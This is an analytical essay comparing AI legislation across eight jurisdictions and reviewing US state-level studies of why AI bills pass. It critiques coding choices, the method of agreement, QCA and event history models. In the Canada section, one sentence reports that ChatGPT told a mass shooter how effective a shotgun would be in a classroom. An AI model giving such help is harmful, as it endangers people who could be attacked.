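### Eight jurisdictions in December 2026

The EU, South Korea and Japan have each passed a statute that covers AI across the whole economy. China, the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States have not, and Brazil's bill is pending.

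China regulates AI heavily without a comprehensive AI statute. University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* describes a "small steps" approach, with separate rules for deepfakes, generative content and human-like AI, a filing system for algorithms and a duty to label AI-made material. Ministries issue these rules, often jointly, and the legislature does not vote on them. Anyone who counts only statutes will wrongly record China as having failed to regulate AI.

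In Britain the Labour Party won a large majority in July 2024 and promised legislation on the most powerful models. Neither Keir Starmer's government nor that of his successor, Andy Burnham, has introduced a bill. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the most significant move so far is a bill by a backbench Labour MP, Alex Sobel, to prohibit superintelligent AI, and backbench bills rarely become law. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that the plans contained no new powers, timetable or obligations on developers, as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported.

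Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the UK government says it wants an international agreement before it regulates AI, and that it hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to get one. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) gives a rival reason for the delay, that ministers cannot agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should address. Draft legislation could help to test these explanations, because a government that was only waiting for other countries would probably have a bill close to ready, while a divided one would not.

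Canada has tried twice to regulate AI. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a larger bill introduced in June 2022, lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. The Liberals had no majority during those years. They gained one in April 2026 through three by-election wins and five defections from other parties, and could then pass laws without opposition support for the first time since 2019 (Narcity, *Liberals return to Parliament with majority after three byelection wins*, 2026).

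The second attempt is Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. It would require social media and AI chatbot companies to act responsibly, and it would bar children under 16 from social media platforms that lack enough safeguards (CityNews, *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking*, 2026). The bill leaves dozens of important questions to later regulations (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). It was still in a House committee in early December, and MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicts changes.

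The killing of eight people at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 is still part of the debate. In September, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had told the killer how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). The government had already introduced C-34, so that report cannot explain why it did so, though it may help the bill pass.

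Brazil's Senate approved a general AI bill, and the Chamber of Deputies received it in March 2025. In June 2026 the Chamber's speaker, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until he had a deal with the Senate (Lins 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). On 5 November the committee was still waiting for an opinion from its rapporteur, the deputy who drafts its report (The Rio Times 2026, *Brazil’s AI Bill and News Copyright*).

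American trade pressure does not seem to explain the delay, because it did not stop the same deputies, under the same speaker, from passing a digital bill that Washington disliked more openly. In July the United States announced a 25 per cent tariff on some Brazilian goods after an inquiry that covered digital trade. Republican members of Congress then asked the US trade office to raise that other bill, on competition among big technology companies, in trade talks (The Rio Times' *Brazil’s Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (2026)). The Chamber passed it on 3 December, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil’s Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026).

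Procedure is a better candidate explanation. The executive drafted the competition bill, and deputies voted in March to let it skip committee review. The AI bill began in the Senate, has about 40 related bills attached to it, and must return to the Senate if deputies change anything. But Motta pulled the competition bill from the floor for lack of consensus only two weeks before it passed, so the AI bill could also move quickly once the parties agree.

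In the United States, the White House briefly considered mandatory government review of the most capable models after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. The order the White House issued in June made the review voluntary, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

### Coding five conditions

Comparing the eight jurisdictions requires coding their circumstances. Each code describes a jurisdiction as of the day its statute passed or, if it has not passed one, as of 1 December 2026.

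- Unified government means that one party or formal coalition held the executive and a majority in every elected chamber that must approve a law. In Japan the ruling party had lost its majority in October 2024, as CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* noted. In South Korea the president's opponents controlled the National Assembly.
- A large AI industry means at least $4.5 billion of private AI investment in 2024. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, give $109.1 billion for the United States, $9.3 billion for China and $4.5 billion for Britain, which ranked third. EU members pass the line only when added together.
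- An existing law to build on means a general data protection statute. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes those of Japan and South Korea, and among the eight only the United States has no national one.
- Trade exposure means that the EU bought at least a tenth of the country's goods exports in 2024. By national customs figures the share was nearly half for Britain, roughly 18 per cent for the United States, 14 for China and Brazil, just under 10 for South Korea, 9 for Japan and 5 for Canada.
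- A recent focusing event means a sudden harm linked to AI, inside the jurisdiction, that made national news in the previous twelve months. South Korea had a scandal over sexual deepfakes in 2024, Canada had Tumbler Ridge, and the United States had the Hugging Face break-in.

The second column records whether national rules bind companies because they make or offer AI. China has such rules, although it has no economy-wide AI statute. Japan has passed one, but it has no rules of this kind.

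| Jurisdiction | Economy-wide AI statute | Binding AI duties | Unified government | Large AI industry | General data law | EU trade exposure | Recent focusing event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Not applicable | None found |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | None found |
| China | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None found |
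| United Kingdom | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None found |
| Canada | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| United States (Congress) | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil | Pending | Pending | No | No | Yes | Yes | None found |

Relying on secondary sources can introduce coding errors into a table like the one above. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a survey from December, says that Japan has no binding rules and describes a draft bill that might change this, without mentioning the statute Japan had passed in May. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* (2025) gives the wording of the Commission's 2021 draft as the EU's definition of AI, but legislators replaced that wording before the Act passed.

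### Eliminating conditions, and undoing the result

The method of agreement can help explain why some jurisdictions have an economy-wide AI statute. If any of the three adopters (the EU, South Korea and Japan) lacked a feature, that feature was not necessary for adoption. A large AI industry was not necessary, because South Korea and Japan lack one by this measure. Neither was a high level of EU trade, since both fall below the threshold, nor a recent focusing event, since the EU and Japan had none. All three adopters share the two remaining features, a general data law and a government that no single party controlled.

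Of the four jurisdictions without a statute, China, Britain and Canada have general data laws, so a data law is not enough to bring about a statute. All four had unified governments, and none of the adopters did. Divided government is therefore the only condition that separates the two groups.

The result is very fragile, and it would be easy to make up a reason for it. For example, parties that need each other's votes might settle on a broad, mild law, while a government with a majority feels free to wait. George Tsebelis's argument that more blocking points make change harder implies the opposite result.

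In the United States, Republicans held both chambers and the presidency but fell short of the 60 Senate votes that most bills need. If "unified" means able to pass an ordinary law without other parties, the United States counts as a divided government with no statute. Divided government alone is then not enough to produce a statute. The pattern that now fits is divided government combined with a general data law, which the United States lacks.

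The combination also fails as an explanation if we use Canada in January 2025, when its first AI bill lapsed, instead of Canada in 2026. At that time Canada had a divided government, a general data law and no AI statute. Comparing Canada's two bills even gives the opposite result, since the bill introduced under a minority government died while the one before a majority government is advancing. That comparison is also confounded, because the two bills cover different things and the shooting happened between them.

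Vietnam, a one-party state, passed an economy-wide AI law, so divided government is not necessary for adoption. If the outcome is defined as binding duties instead of a statute, China counts as an adopter and Japan no longer does. Divided government is then ruled out at the first step of the comparison, and no single condition separates adopters from non-adopters.

The sociologist Stanley Lieberson explained in 1991 why comparing a few cases can mislead. He imagined two drunk drivers who each run a red light. One hits a car coming from the right, and the other meets no car. The method of difference rules out drunkenness and the red light because both drivers share them, which leaves the car from the right as the cause of the accident. This reasoning fails because it assumes that a cause always produces its effect, that causes do not combine, and that no relevant factor is missing or miscoded.

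There are also too few cases. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and eight jurisdictions can cover at most eight of them. A condition can also match the outcomes by chance. If each cell in a column were filled by a coin toss, the column would match the seven settled outcomes, or reverse them exactly, one time in 64. The chance that at least one of five columns would do so is about 8 per cent, rising to 27 per cent for a researcher who tried twenty conditions.

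China and the United Kingdom are the most useful rows to compare. They have identical codes on all five conditions, but only China has binding AI rules. No combination of these five conditions could explain that difference, so something else must matter. One obvious candidate is that Chinese ministries can issue such rules without a legislative vote. Formal methods such as qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) handle combinations of conditions better, but they also need the right conditions in the table.

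### South Korea and Japan

Comparing two similar jurisdictions allows a researcher to check each code against the legislative record. South Korea and Japan passed their AI laws five months apart, and both had started with voluntary guidance. South Korea announced a national AI strategy in 2019 and ethical standards in 2020, according to *A Tough Balancing Act*. Japan issued its guidelines in January 2022, according to CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*. Neither country had private AI investment close to American or Chinese levels.

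| | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 26 December 2024 | 28 May 2025 |
| Origin | 19 bills, merged | One government bill, based on an expert report |
| Duties on companies | Risk management, explanations and human oversight for "high-impact" AI; notices and labels for generative AI | To "endeavour to cooperate" with government measures |
| Banned uses | None | None |
| Enforcement | Corrective orders; fines up to 30 million won (about $21,000) | Guidance and advice; possibly public naming |
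| Central body | Committee under the president | Headquarters under the prime minister |

Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* places the EU's law at the strict end, Japan's at the light end and South Korea's between them. The Japanese and South Korean laws are closer than this ranking suggests. Only six of the Korean law's 43 articles put obligations on businesses (International Bar Association, *South Korea hopes to become AI leader*). The Korean government also suspended fines for at least a year after the law took effect in January 2026 (Lee, 2026, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). Japan's government told parliament that it would issue guidance to businesses that use AI maliciously, that it might publicly warn about harmful services, and that foreign companies must cooperate too (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The National Bureau of Asian Research's *Japan's Hybrid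 Approach to AI Governance* warns against reading Japan's law as "hands-off".

Conditions common to Japan and Korea can explain the similarities between their AI laws, but not the differences. Japan ranked twelfth in the world for private AI investment, and its government wanted to increase that investment. Korean lawmakers say that 80 to 90 per cent of their own law promotes industry. This shared aim cannot explain why Korea added legal duties and Japan did not. Neither can general data laws, which both countries have, or trade with the EU, which takes a similar share of each country's exports.

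Korea had a deepfake scandal and Japan did not, but this difference can explain at most the strength of the labelling duty in Korea's AI law. In 2024 users of the messaging service Telegram were found to be making sexual images, mostly of underage girls, with AI. Legislators had first introduced an AI bill in July 2020 (OECD, 2026). By August 2024, as the scandal was breaking, members of both main parties had already proposed six, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kwon Chil-seung, Democratic Party Lawmaker Who Proposed the 'AI Basic Act'*. The Assembly responded to the scandal with a separate law that made it a crime to view such images, while the AI law only requires a label on them. The scandal may have strengthened that labelling duty, and comparing the bills from before and after August would show whether it did.

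Another explanation, from the CSIS paper on Japan's light touch, is that the ruling party's loss of its majority made ambitious legislation difficult. The paper also mentions President Trump's repeal of the Biden administration's AI order. South Korea seems to be a counterexample to the first point. Its president declared martial law in December 2024 and was impeached, but the Assembly still passed the AI law weeks later with 260 votes from 264 members, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

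That refutation depends on coding "unified government" in a way that treats two different situations as one. In South Korea the opposition had a majority in the only chamber and could pass laws by itself, while in Japan no party could. If the condition is instead "some party can pass a law alone", the two countries differ and the comparison no longer refutes the explanation. The Korean vote is still some evidence against the explanation, because the law passed almost unanimously and so did not depend on one party's majority.

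The timing of decisions can rule out some explanations. Japan had chosen voluntary guidelines by 2022, before the ruling party lost its majority in October 2024, so the lost majority cannot explain that choice. But Japan reconsidered in 2024. In May, the government's AI Strategy Council released a paper asking whether binding rules might become necessary, and a working group floated a stricter draft law, according to *Global AI Governance Overview*. The question is why Japan dropped the idea before the government introduced its bill. The October election and Trump's repeal of Biden's AI executive order in January 2025 both fall in that interval. If the council's minutes show that it had abandoned binding duties before October, neither event can be the cause.

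Korea's record suggests that the drafting process helps explain why its AI law was adopted. The bill that failed when the previous Assembly's term ended in May 2024 included the principle of allowing AI products first and regulating them afterwards. Civic groups strongly opposed it, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Dangun Law Repeal Bills Also Fail*. Only one of the seven lawmakers who proposed that bill won a seat in the next Assembly, so persistent sponsors cannot explain why a law passed seven months after the bill failed. The science ministry did persist, and was urging the Assembly to act in April 2024 while its experts reviewed the EU's AI Act (Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations*).

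In this account, legislators had to merge 19 competing bills and satisfy critics who had helped to defeat the previous one, and the duties were among the concessions they made. Japan's bill came from the government and its advisers, who did not have to merge rival texts. This is the best supported of the explanations, but it needs evidence about individual clauses. It predicts that the duties came from bills whose sponsors answered to the civic groups, and it is wrong if they came from the ministry's own drafts. ECIPE's *Korea's New AI Law* describes Korean lawmaking as driven by the executive, which is some reason to suspect that the duties came from the ministry. A report by the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, which APC supported, criticizes the law for leaving out key regulations that the civic groups had wanted.

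Another possible explanation is that South Korea copied from the EU. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* says the law drew concepts from the EU's Act, while ECIPE denies that it is a copy. Officials in both South Korea and Japan could read the EU text, so this explanation must also account for why Korea borrowed duties and Japan did not.

### Comparisons of the EU, the United States and China

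Most published comparisons set the EU beside the United States and China. Many describe the rules usefully, but a comparison explains why rules differ only if it measures the supposed cause separately from the rules and specifies what the rules would have been if that cause had been different.

The University of Turku post names three drivers: values, the technology sector and institutions. It attributes the EU's rules to a commitment to fundamental rights, the American approach to a preference for private innovation, and the Chinese approach to a balance between development and security. Researchers usually learn a government's values partly from its laws, so values inferred this way will always match the laws. The post attributes the EU's delay of its high-risk rules to an economy of small firms that strict rules would hurt. Those firms also existed in 2024, when the EU adopted the rules,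 so they cannot explain the change on their own.

The post also says that Silicon Valley's influence has held back federal law. But California, where those companies are based, has passed a frontier-model law, which suggests that influence alone does not determine whether such laws pass. The point about institutions is stronger. The EU can make one rule for all its members, while American states can legislate when Congress does not. Those arrangements are much older than AI, and they help explain why American rules come from states, but not how strict the rules are.

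The EU, the US and China differ in almost everything, so comparing all three cannot rule out any of the differences as the cause of their different AI laws. Adding more possible causes makes this worse. A claim about two jurisdictions, or about one before and after a change, gives the reader more to check.

Some authors say explicitly that they only describe policies. Prabhakar and colleagues score the policies of eight jurisdictions as written, tie each score to a provision, and state that they do not estimate outcomes. They chose the cases deliberately and say the sample is not representative. Their scores could serve as the dependent variable in someone else's explanation.

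CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares six American state bills with European and voluntary frameworks, and concludes that the strictest proposals failed while those closer to industry practice became law. Because the comparison includes a bill that failed, California's SB 1047, it could have contradicted this conclusion. Illinois, with its compulsory yearly audits, already fits the conclusion poorly. The comparison also doesn't show whether bills passed because they were mild or whether sponsors softened bills that were already likely to pass.

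*Exploring National Artificial Intelligence Policy Trajectories Through Democracy* (McIlvaney, 2025), an undergraduate thesis, tested one possible cause, electoral democracy, on many more countries. McIlvaney compared 69 countries' electoral democracy scores with the number of AI policies they had in each of four OECD categories, and found no statistically significant relationship. McIlvaney measured democracy independently of the laws, and the test could have shown the hypothesis to be false. But the policy count doesn't reflect strictness, so Japan's statute and the EU's would each count as one policy.

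## Comparing many bills and states

Eight jurisdictions were too few to separate the possible causes. The American states have fifty legislatures that work in broadly similar ways, and they have produced thousands of AI bills since 2017, with a public record of what happened to each. Several research teams have used these records to study which conditions are associated with adoption. Their findings on wealth and party control seem to conflict because the teams counted different things.

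### How an event history model works

An event history model estimates the chance that a state adopts a policy in a given year if it has not already done so. The data have one row for each state in each year, with an outcome of 0 before the state adopts and 1 in the year it does. The state then leaves the data set, because the model covers only first adoptions. States that never adopt stay in until the end, so they count as evidence too. Conditions such as unemployment can change from year to year in the data, which a single snapshot of adopters and non-adopters would miss.

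The usual equation is a logit, the form used earlier for pairs of states:

log(h / (1 − h)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here h is the probability that a state adopts this year, given that it has not adopted before, and h / (1 − h) is the odds. The x's are the state's characteristics that year. Each b is the change in the logarithm of the odds when its x rises by one unit and the others stay the same. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power b gives the odds ratio, the number that multiplies the odds. If a state has a 10 per cent chance of adopting, its odds are 1 to 9. An odds ratio of 2 makes the odds 2 to 9, which raises the probability to about 18 per cent, slightly less than double.

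Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry brought the method to American state policy in 1990 with a study of lotteries. *A Discrete Time Hazard Model of Lottery Adoption* (Caudill, Ford and Mixon, 1995) later used a logit model and found that a state was more likely to start a lottery if a bordering state had one. Lotteries suit the method well because a state either has one or does not, but AI laws are harder to study this way.

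### The first AI laws, 2017 to 2022

The best-known application to AI is *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (2024), by Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues. They started with the 181 AI bills that the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) listed for 2018 to 2022. States had enacted 27 of them. Their 15 predictors covered the state's economy, the education and health of its population, its politics, the professionalism of its legislature, adoption by similar or neighbouring states, earlier AI bills and the passage of time.

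The table shows six of the 15. The coefficients and standard errors come from the study, and the other columns are calculated from them. The last column shows what would happen to a state that otherwise had a 10 per cent chance of adopting that year.

| Predictor | Coefficient (standard error) | Odds ratio | 95 per cent interval | 10 per cent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment one point higher | −1.04 (0.51) | 0.35 | 0.13 to 0.96 | 4 per cent |
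| Inflation one point higher | −2.51 (0.61) | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.27 | 1 per cent |
| Democrats control the state government | 2.19 (1.23) | 8.9 | 0.8 to 100 | 50 per cent |
| A bordering state has adopted | 0.86 (0.94) | 2.4 | 0.4 to 15 | 21 per cent |
| An ideologically similar state has adopted | −1.95 (1.23) | 0.14 | 0.01 to 1.6 | 2 per cent |
| One year later | 2.94 (0.60) | 19 | 6 to 61 | 68 per cent |

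Democratic control has the largest odds ratio of any political variable, but the estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Its confidence interval runs from a slight reduction in the odds of adoption to a hundredfold increase. Parinandi and colleagues wrote that states under Democratic control were more likely to adopt, while Jacobson and colleagues cited the same study for the opposite view of one-party control. The estimate is too imprecise to support either reading firmly.

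The lack of a significant effect for neighbours does not show that states ignored one another, because the interval includes a fifteenfold increase. In a second version of the model, which kept states in the data after their first law, the coefficient turned slightly negative (−0.20). In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), Parinandi called variables of this type the best available solution but not a great one, because simultaneous laws can look like copying. Parinandi added that the result does not mean diffusion isn't happening. The study of pairs of states described earlier also found no effect of distance.

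The team then used nearly the same predictors to model the introduction of bills instead of their adoption. Higher unemployment still went with lower odds of an introduction, though the coefficient was smaller (−0.41). Democratic control made no difference (0.02), but each additional percentage point in Trump's vote share reduced the odds by about 11 per cent, so ten points would reduce them by about 70 per cent.

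Party mattered more when legislators voted. Parinandi and colleagues analysed 3,003 individual votes and separated consumer protection bills from the rest, which were mostly about economic development. On consumer protection bills, a Republican's probability of voting yes was about 84 per cent, compared with 99.8 per cent for a Democrat. On the other bills they found no clear party difference. Even 84 per cent is high, which shows how few doubtful bills reach a final vote, so roll calls are little help in explaining why most bills fail.

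### Problems with the adoption model

Colorado and Illinois each enacted at least two of the 27 laws, so there are at most 25 first adoptions. That is fewer than two for each predictor, and a common rule of thumb for logistic regression is about ten. With so few adoptions, estimates tend to be too large, and a handful of states can change them substantially. The coefficient on legislative professionalism, 3.45 with a standard error of 4.53, is compatible with almost any effect. The researchers also tried a variable for whether one party held both chambers, but it dropped out of the model because it predicted adoption perfectly. This usually happens when every state in one group has the same outcome, for example if no state with a split legislature adopted a law.

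Some statistical methods can partly remedy this shortage. *From Proposals to Enactment*, a study of AI bills in Congress, had even less to work with, since only 4.23 per cent of the bills had reached any final outcome. It used a logistic regression with a ridge penalty, which pulls every coefficient towards zero unless the data support it strongly. The penalty makes wild estimates less likely, but the estimates still rest on few successes.

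Inflation poses a different problem because Parinandi and colleagues used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year. Six years of data therefore contain only six values of inflation, however many states there are. They corrected their standard errors for repeated observations of the same state, but not for fifty states sharing one year's inflation, so the interval in the table is almost certainly too narrow. *Duration Dependence, Functional Form, and Corrected Standard Errors*, a methodological article that reanalyses the lottery data, criticizes research on state adoption for largely ignoring such dependence over time and between places.

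The model also includes a straight-line trend, under which the odds of adoption multiply by 19 every year. A rise in inflation of about 1.2 points cancels one year of that trend (2.94 / 2.51). The inflation coefficient therefore mostly bends the trend downwards in 2021 and 2022, when prices rose fast. Anything else that slowed adoption in those two years would produce the same coefficient. The data source could have had this effect, because NCSL had last updated it on 26 August 2022. A law signed later that year would count as a failure to adopt unless the researchers caught it when they checked each bill's status.

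Unemployment is better evidence than inflation because it differs between states. But it peaked everywhere in 2020, when the pandemic also cut many legislative sessions short. A model with a separate term for each year would remove the effect of anything all states shared that year. Inflation would then drop out, and unemployment would still show an effect only if states with higher unemployment adopted fewer measures than other states in the same year.

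To explain why a bad economy would discourage AI laws, Parinandi and colleagues suggest that voters see AI as a destroyer of jobs, and that lawmakers worry about how embracing it would look when people are out of work. They did not test this explanation, since their model contains no measure of what voters thought or lawmakers feared, and they call for further research on the mechanism. The roll-call results fit this explanation poorly, because in the pooled analysis legislators were more likely to vote yes when unemployment and inflation were high. The researchers reply that legislators may see the value of such bills in hard times but delay adopting them until times improve.

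The team could run a sharper test with its own data. Fear of seeming to promote AI should hold back bills that promote it, such as the one that set up Utah's partnership between universities and companies in 2020, but not bills that restrict it, which might even become more attractive in a recession. The team had already sorted the bills into roughly these two types for the roll-call analysis, and could fit an adoption model to each. If adoption of both types fell equally when unemployment rose, a shortage of legislative time would be a better explanation than this fear.

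Another difficulty is that the model counts the Utah law as the same event as Colorado's 2021 law against discrimination by insurers' algorithms. *Regulate, Promote, or Study?* (Langehennig and Roney, 2026) searched about 1.45 million state bills, found 3,124 on AI, and classified 61.7 per cent of those as regulatory. One in four was purely procedural, creating a study or a task force, so a data set can count a state as an adopter even if the state has regulated nothing.

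### Combinations of conditions

Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which the sociologist Charles Ragin developed in the 1980s, is a method for finding combinations of conditions that are enough to produce an outcome. Several combinations can lead to the same outcome. A regression coefficient, by contrast, is the effect of one condition with the others held constant. Rubinson and Ragin (2025), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research*, present QCA as a formal version of the comparisons that case-study researchers already make.

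The researcher first scores every case between 0 and 1 on each condition and on the outcome (calibration). A case's score on a combination of conditions, or configuration, is its lowest score on any condition in it, so a state that scores 0.8 on "young" and 0.6 on "Democratic" scores 0.6 on "young and Democratic". The researcher then lists every possible combination and keeps those whose cases nearly all have the outcome. Finally, the researcher uses Boolean algebra to remove redundant conditions. For example, if rich Democratic states are active whether they are young or old, age is redundant.

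Two numbers describe how good a configuration is:

consistency = Σ min(x, y) / Σ x

coverage = Σ min(x, y) / Σ y

Here x is a case's score on the configuration, y is its score on the outcome, and the sums run over all cases. If every score is 0 or 1, consistency is the share of cases with the configuration that also have the outcome, and coverage is the share of cases with the outcome that also have the configuration. In the comparison of eight jurisdictions, the combination of divided government and a general data law matched every settled case, so both numbers were 1. If Canada in January 2025 replaces Canada in 2026, four cases have the configuration and three of those have the statute, so consistency falls to 0.75 while coverage stays at 1. Researchers often want consistency of at least 0.8 before they call a configuration sufficient.

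Neither number tests whether a pattern arose by chance. Braumoeller (2015), in *Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, points out that the method cannot assess how likely its patterns would be by chance, and that it implicitly runs many tests at once. Gibson and Vann (2016), in *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, adapted a simple check of whether the method returns a configuration from random data. Hug, in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, thinks the method is justified for testing deterministic hypotheses with error-free measures, which few research areas can supply. Adding cases does not solve the problem. In simulations, Arel-Bundock (2022), in *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, found that the algorithms often need large data sets but are very sensitive to the errors that large data sets bring.

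### Two Brookings analyses

*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) uses QCA to explain how many AI bills legislators introduced in each state. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published it in January. It covers 385 bills and five conditions: the age of the population, income per head, poverty, the governor's party and how the state usually votes.

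A young population with a Democratic-leaning electorate was associated with many bills, as was high income with a Democratic governor. California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Washington had both configurations. Three configurations were associated with few bills: a Republican-leaning electorate, an older population with low income, and an older population with a Republican governor. Denford and colleagues conclude that states face two barriers, capacity and ideology.

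The analysis reports coverage in bands from low to very high but gives no consistency scores. The coverage bands show that young Democratic states account for much of the activity, but without consistency scores a reader can't tell how many young Democratic states were inactive. The analysis also explains high and low activity for each of three bill themes and for the total. This produces twenty configurations for eight outcomes, all from the same fifty states, which is the situation Braumoeller warned about.

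At least one state, Virginia, seems to be miscoded. The results on transparency bills list it as a Democratic-leaning state with a Republican governor, while the results on governance bills list it as a rich state with a Democratic governor. Its governor was a Republican throughout 2025. The mistake may be only in the write-up, but two or three states are enough to determine whether some of these configurations hold.

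The two-barrier conclusion also comes in two forms. In one passage, states legislate when either capacity or motivation is strong enough, while in another, AI legislation depends on both. Texas, which is young and leans Republican, could be active under the first version but should not be under the second. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* reported that by late June 2025 Texas had passed more AI legislation than any other state, which supports the "either" version, at least where passage is the outcome.

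In the second analysis, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) examined whether 386 bills had passed by 20 October 2025, and added measures of each state's business environment and workforce skills. States had passed 38.6 per cent of the bills on responsible governance, which mostly concern how government manages AI, compared with 15.5 per cent of those on transparency. About 80 per cent of the transparency bills were still pending.

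Few bills had passed or failed, so the researchers explained why bills had not passed, counting pending and failed bills together. They found four configurations.

| Configuration | Reason that Denford and colleagues offer |
|---|---|
| Weak business environment | Industry does not demand rules, so nobody pushes complex bills forward |
| Workforce with few advanced skills | Legislators lack local experts to consult |
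| High income and a Democratic-leaning electorate | Powerful technology companies persuade legislators to stall |
| Democratic governor and a Republican-leaning electorate | Republican legislators deny the governor a victory |

In the first row, bills stall because industry is too weak to ask for them, and in the third because it is strong enough to stop them. Both can be true, since QCA allows for different paths to the same result, and business might want rules in one state and oppose them in another. But the researchers did not measure what companies asked for in either group of states, and they call the third explanation speculation. Without that evidence, any level of industry strength can explain a stalled bill. To make the explanations refutable, someone would have to use lobbying registers to predict which states have companies that support AI bills, and then check whether those bills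 pass.

A more basic difficulty is that most bills do not pass in any given state. If four-fifths of the bills in nearly every state are pending or dead, almost any group of states, even one chosen alphabetically, will show a consistent pattern of non-passage. Calibration can correct for this by scoring each state against the others, but the article does not give the thresholds it used. The bills counted as "not passed" in October include both bills that legislators had rejected and bills they could still take up in 2026.

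### What helps a single bill pass

Other researchers have used the bill, rather than the state, as the unit of analysis. Kim's 2025 Georgia Tech doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, uses the full text of more than 600 AI bills from all fifty states between 2017 and 2025. Kim measured how similar the texts were, sorted them into ten themes with a topic model (a program that groups documents by the words they share), and used logistic regression to find which factors were associated with passage.

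Bills did better if their sponsor was on the same side as both the legislature and the governor. They also did better with more co-sponsors and in states with more technology jobs or greater institutional capacity. They did worse in states that voted more Republican for president, had more educated populations or had larger economies. Kim suggests that the last two results may reflect more complicated disputes among interested groups and more demanding procedures. Like the optics explanation in the study by Parinandi and colleagues, this is a plausible reading of a coefficient that still needs separate evidence.

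In the text comparison, Kim found that states reuse little of each other's text. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a 2026 conference paper on a similar collection of bills, found that what they do copy is mostly definitions. Kim also found that legislators often reintroduce the same bill in later sessions. The regression can therefore count one proposal pursued over several years as failures and a success, as with SB 1047 and SB 53, and states with persistent sponsors will seem to have low passage rates.

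A bill also has to clear several stages, and different things may matter at each. Khan, Akengin and colleagues, in *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, examined 1,419 state bills from 2017 to 2026 with a two-stage model. The first stage estimates the chance that a bill reaches a floor vote, and the second estimates the chance that a bill becomes law once it has reached one. The main barrier in the first stage was referral to a specialist committee. In the second, support across party lines was decisive. This need not conflict with Kim's finding about sponsors, because a majority-party sponsor may get a bill to the floor and votes from the other party may then decide whether it becomes law. A single regression on passage would not separate these two effects.

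### The studies side by side

| Study | What it explains | Wealth | Party | Legislative capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parinandi and colleagues | A state's first AI law, to 2022 | Larger economies adopted more (weak evidence); income per head made no difference | Democratic control helped (weak evidence) | No clear effect |
| Denford and colleagues, January | Number of bills introduced in a state | Rich states with Democratic governors had more | Democratic-leaning states had more | Not measured directly |
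| Denford and colleagues, March | Bills not passed by October 2025 | Rich Democratic-leaning states had more unpassed bills | Mixed | Less skilled workforces went with non-passage |
| Kim | Whether a bill passed, 2017 to 2025 | Larger economies lowered the chance | Sponsors aligned with those in power did better; Republican-voting states passed fewer | Greater capacity raised the chance |

A larger economy appears to help in the first row and to hurt in the last. Both results can be right, because the first concerns states and the last concerns bills. Suppose a small state has five AI bills, each with a 20 per cent chance of passing, and a large state has forty, each with a 5 per cent chance. If the bills are independent, the small state has a 67 per cent chance of enacting at least one, and the large state has an 87 per cent chance. The large state is more likely to enact a law, even though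 each of its bills is only a quarter as likely to pass. The first kind of result is the relevant one for explaining why California has an AI law, and the second for explaining why a particular California bill died.

Two studies disagree about education because they measure it differently. In Kim's regression, bills fared worse in educated states, whereas the March analysis by Denford and colleagues linked a low-skilled workforce to bills not passing. Their index of workforce skills combines education with patents, science degrees and the share of high-tech jobs. Kim found that education and technology jobs had opposite associations with bills' success, so an index that combines them could be associated with either outcome.

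Parinandi and colleagues' null result on capacity is too imprecise to contradict either Kim or the study of pairs of states. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of the reports that state AI committees publish, cites earlier research that found states with such committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. But legislators who already intend to regulate AI are also more likely to set up a committee, so the committees may not cause the laws.

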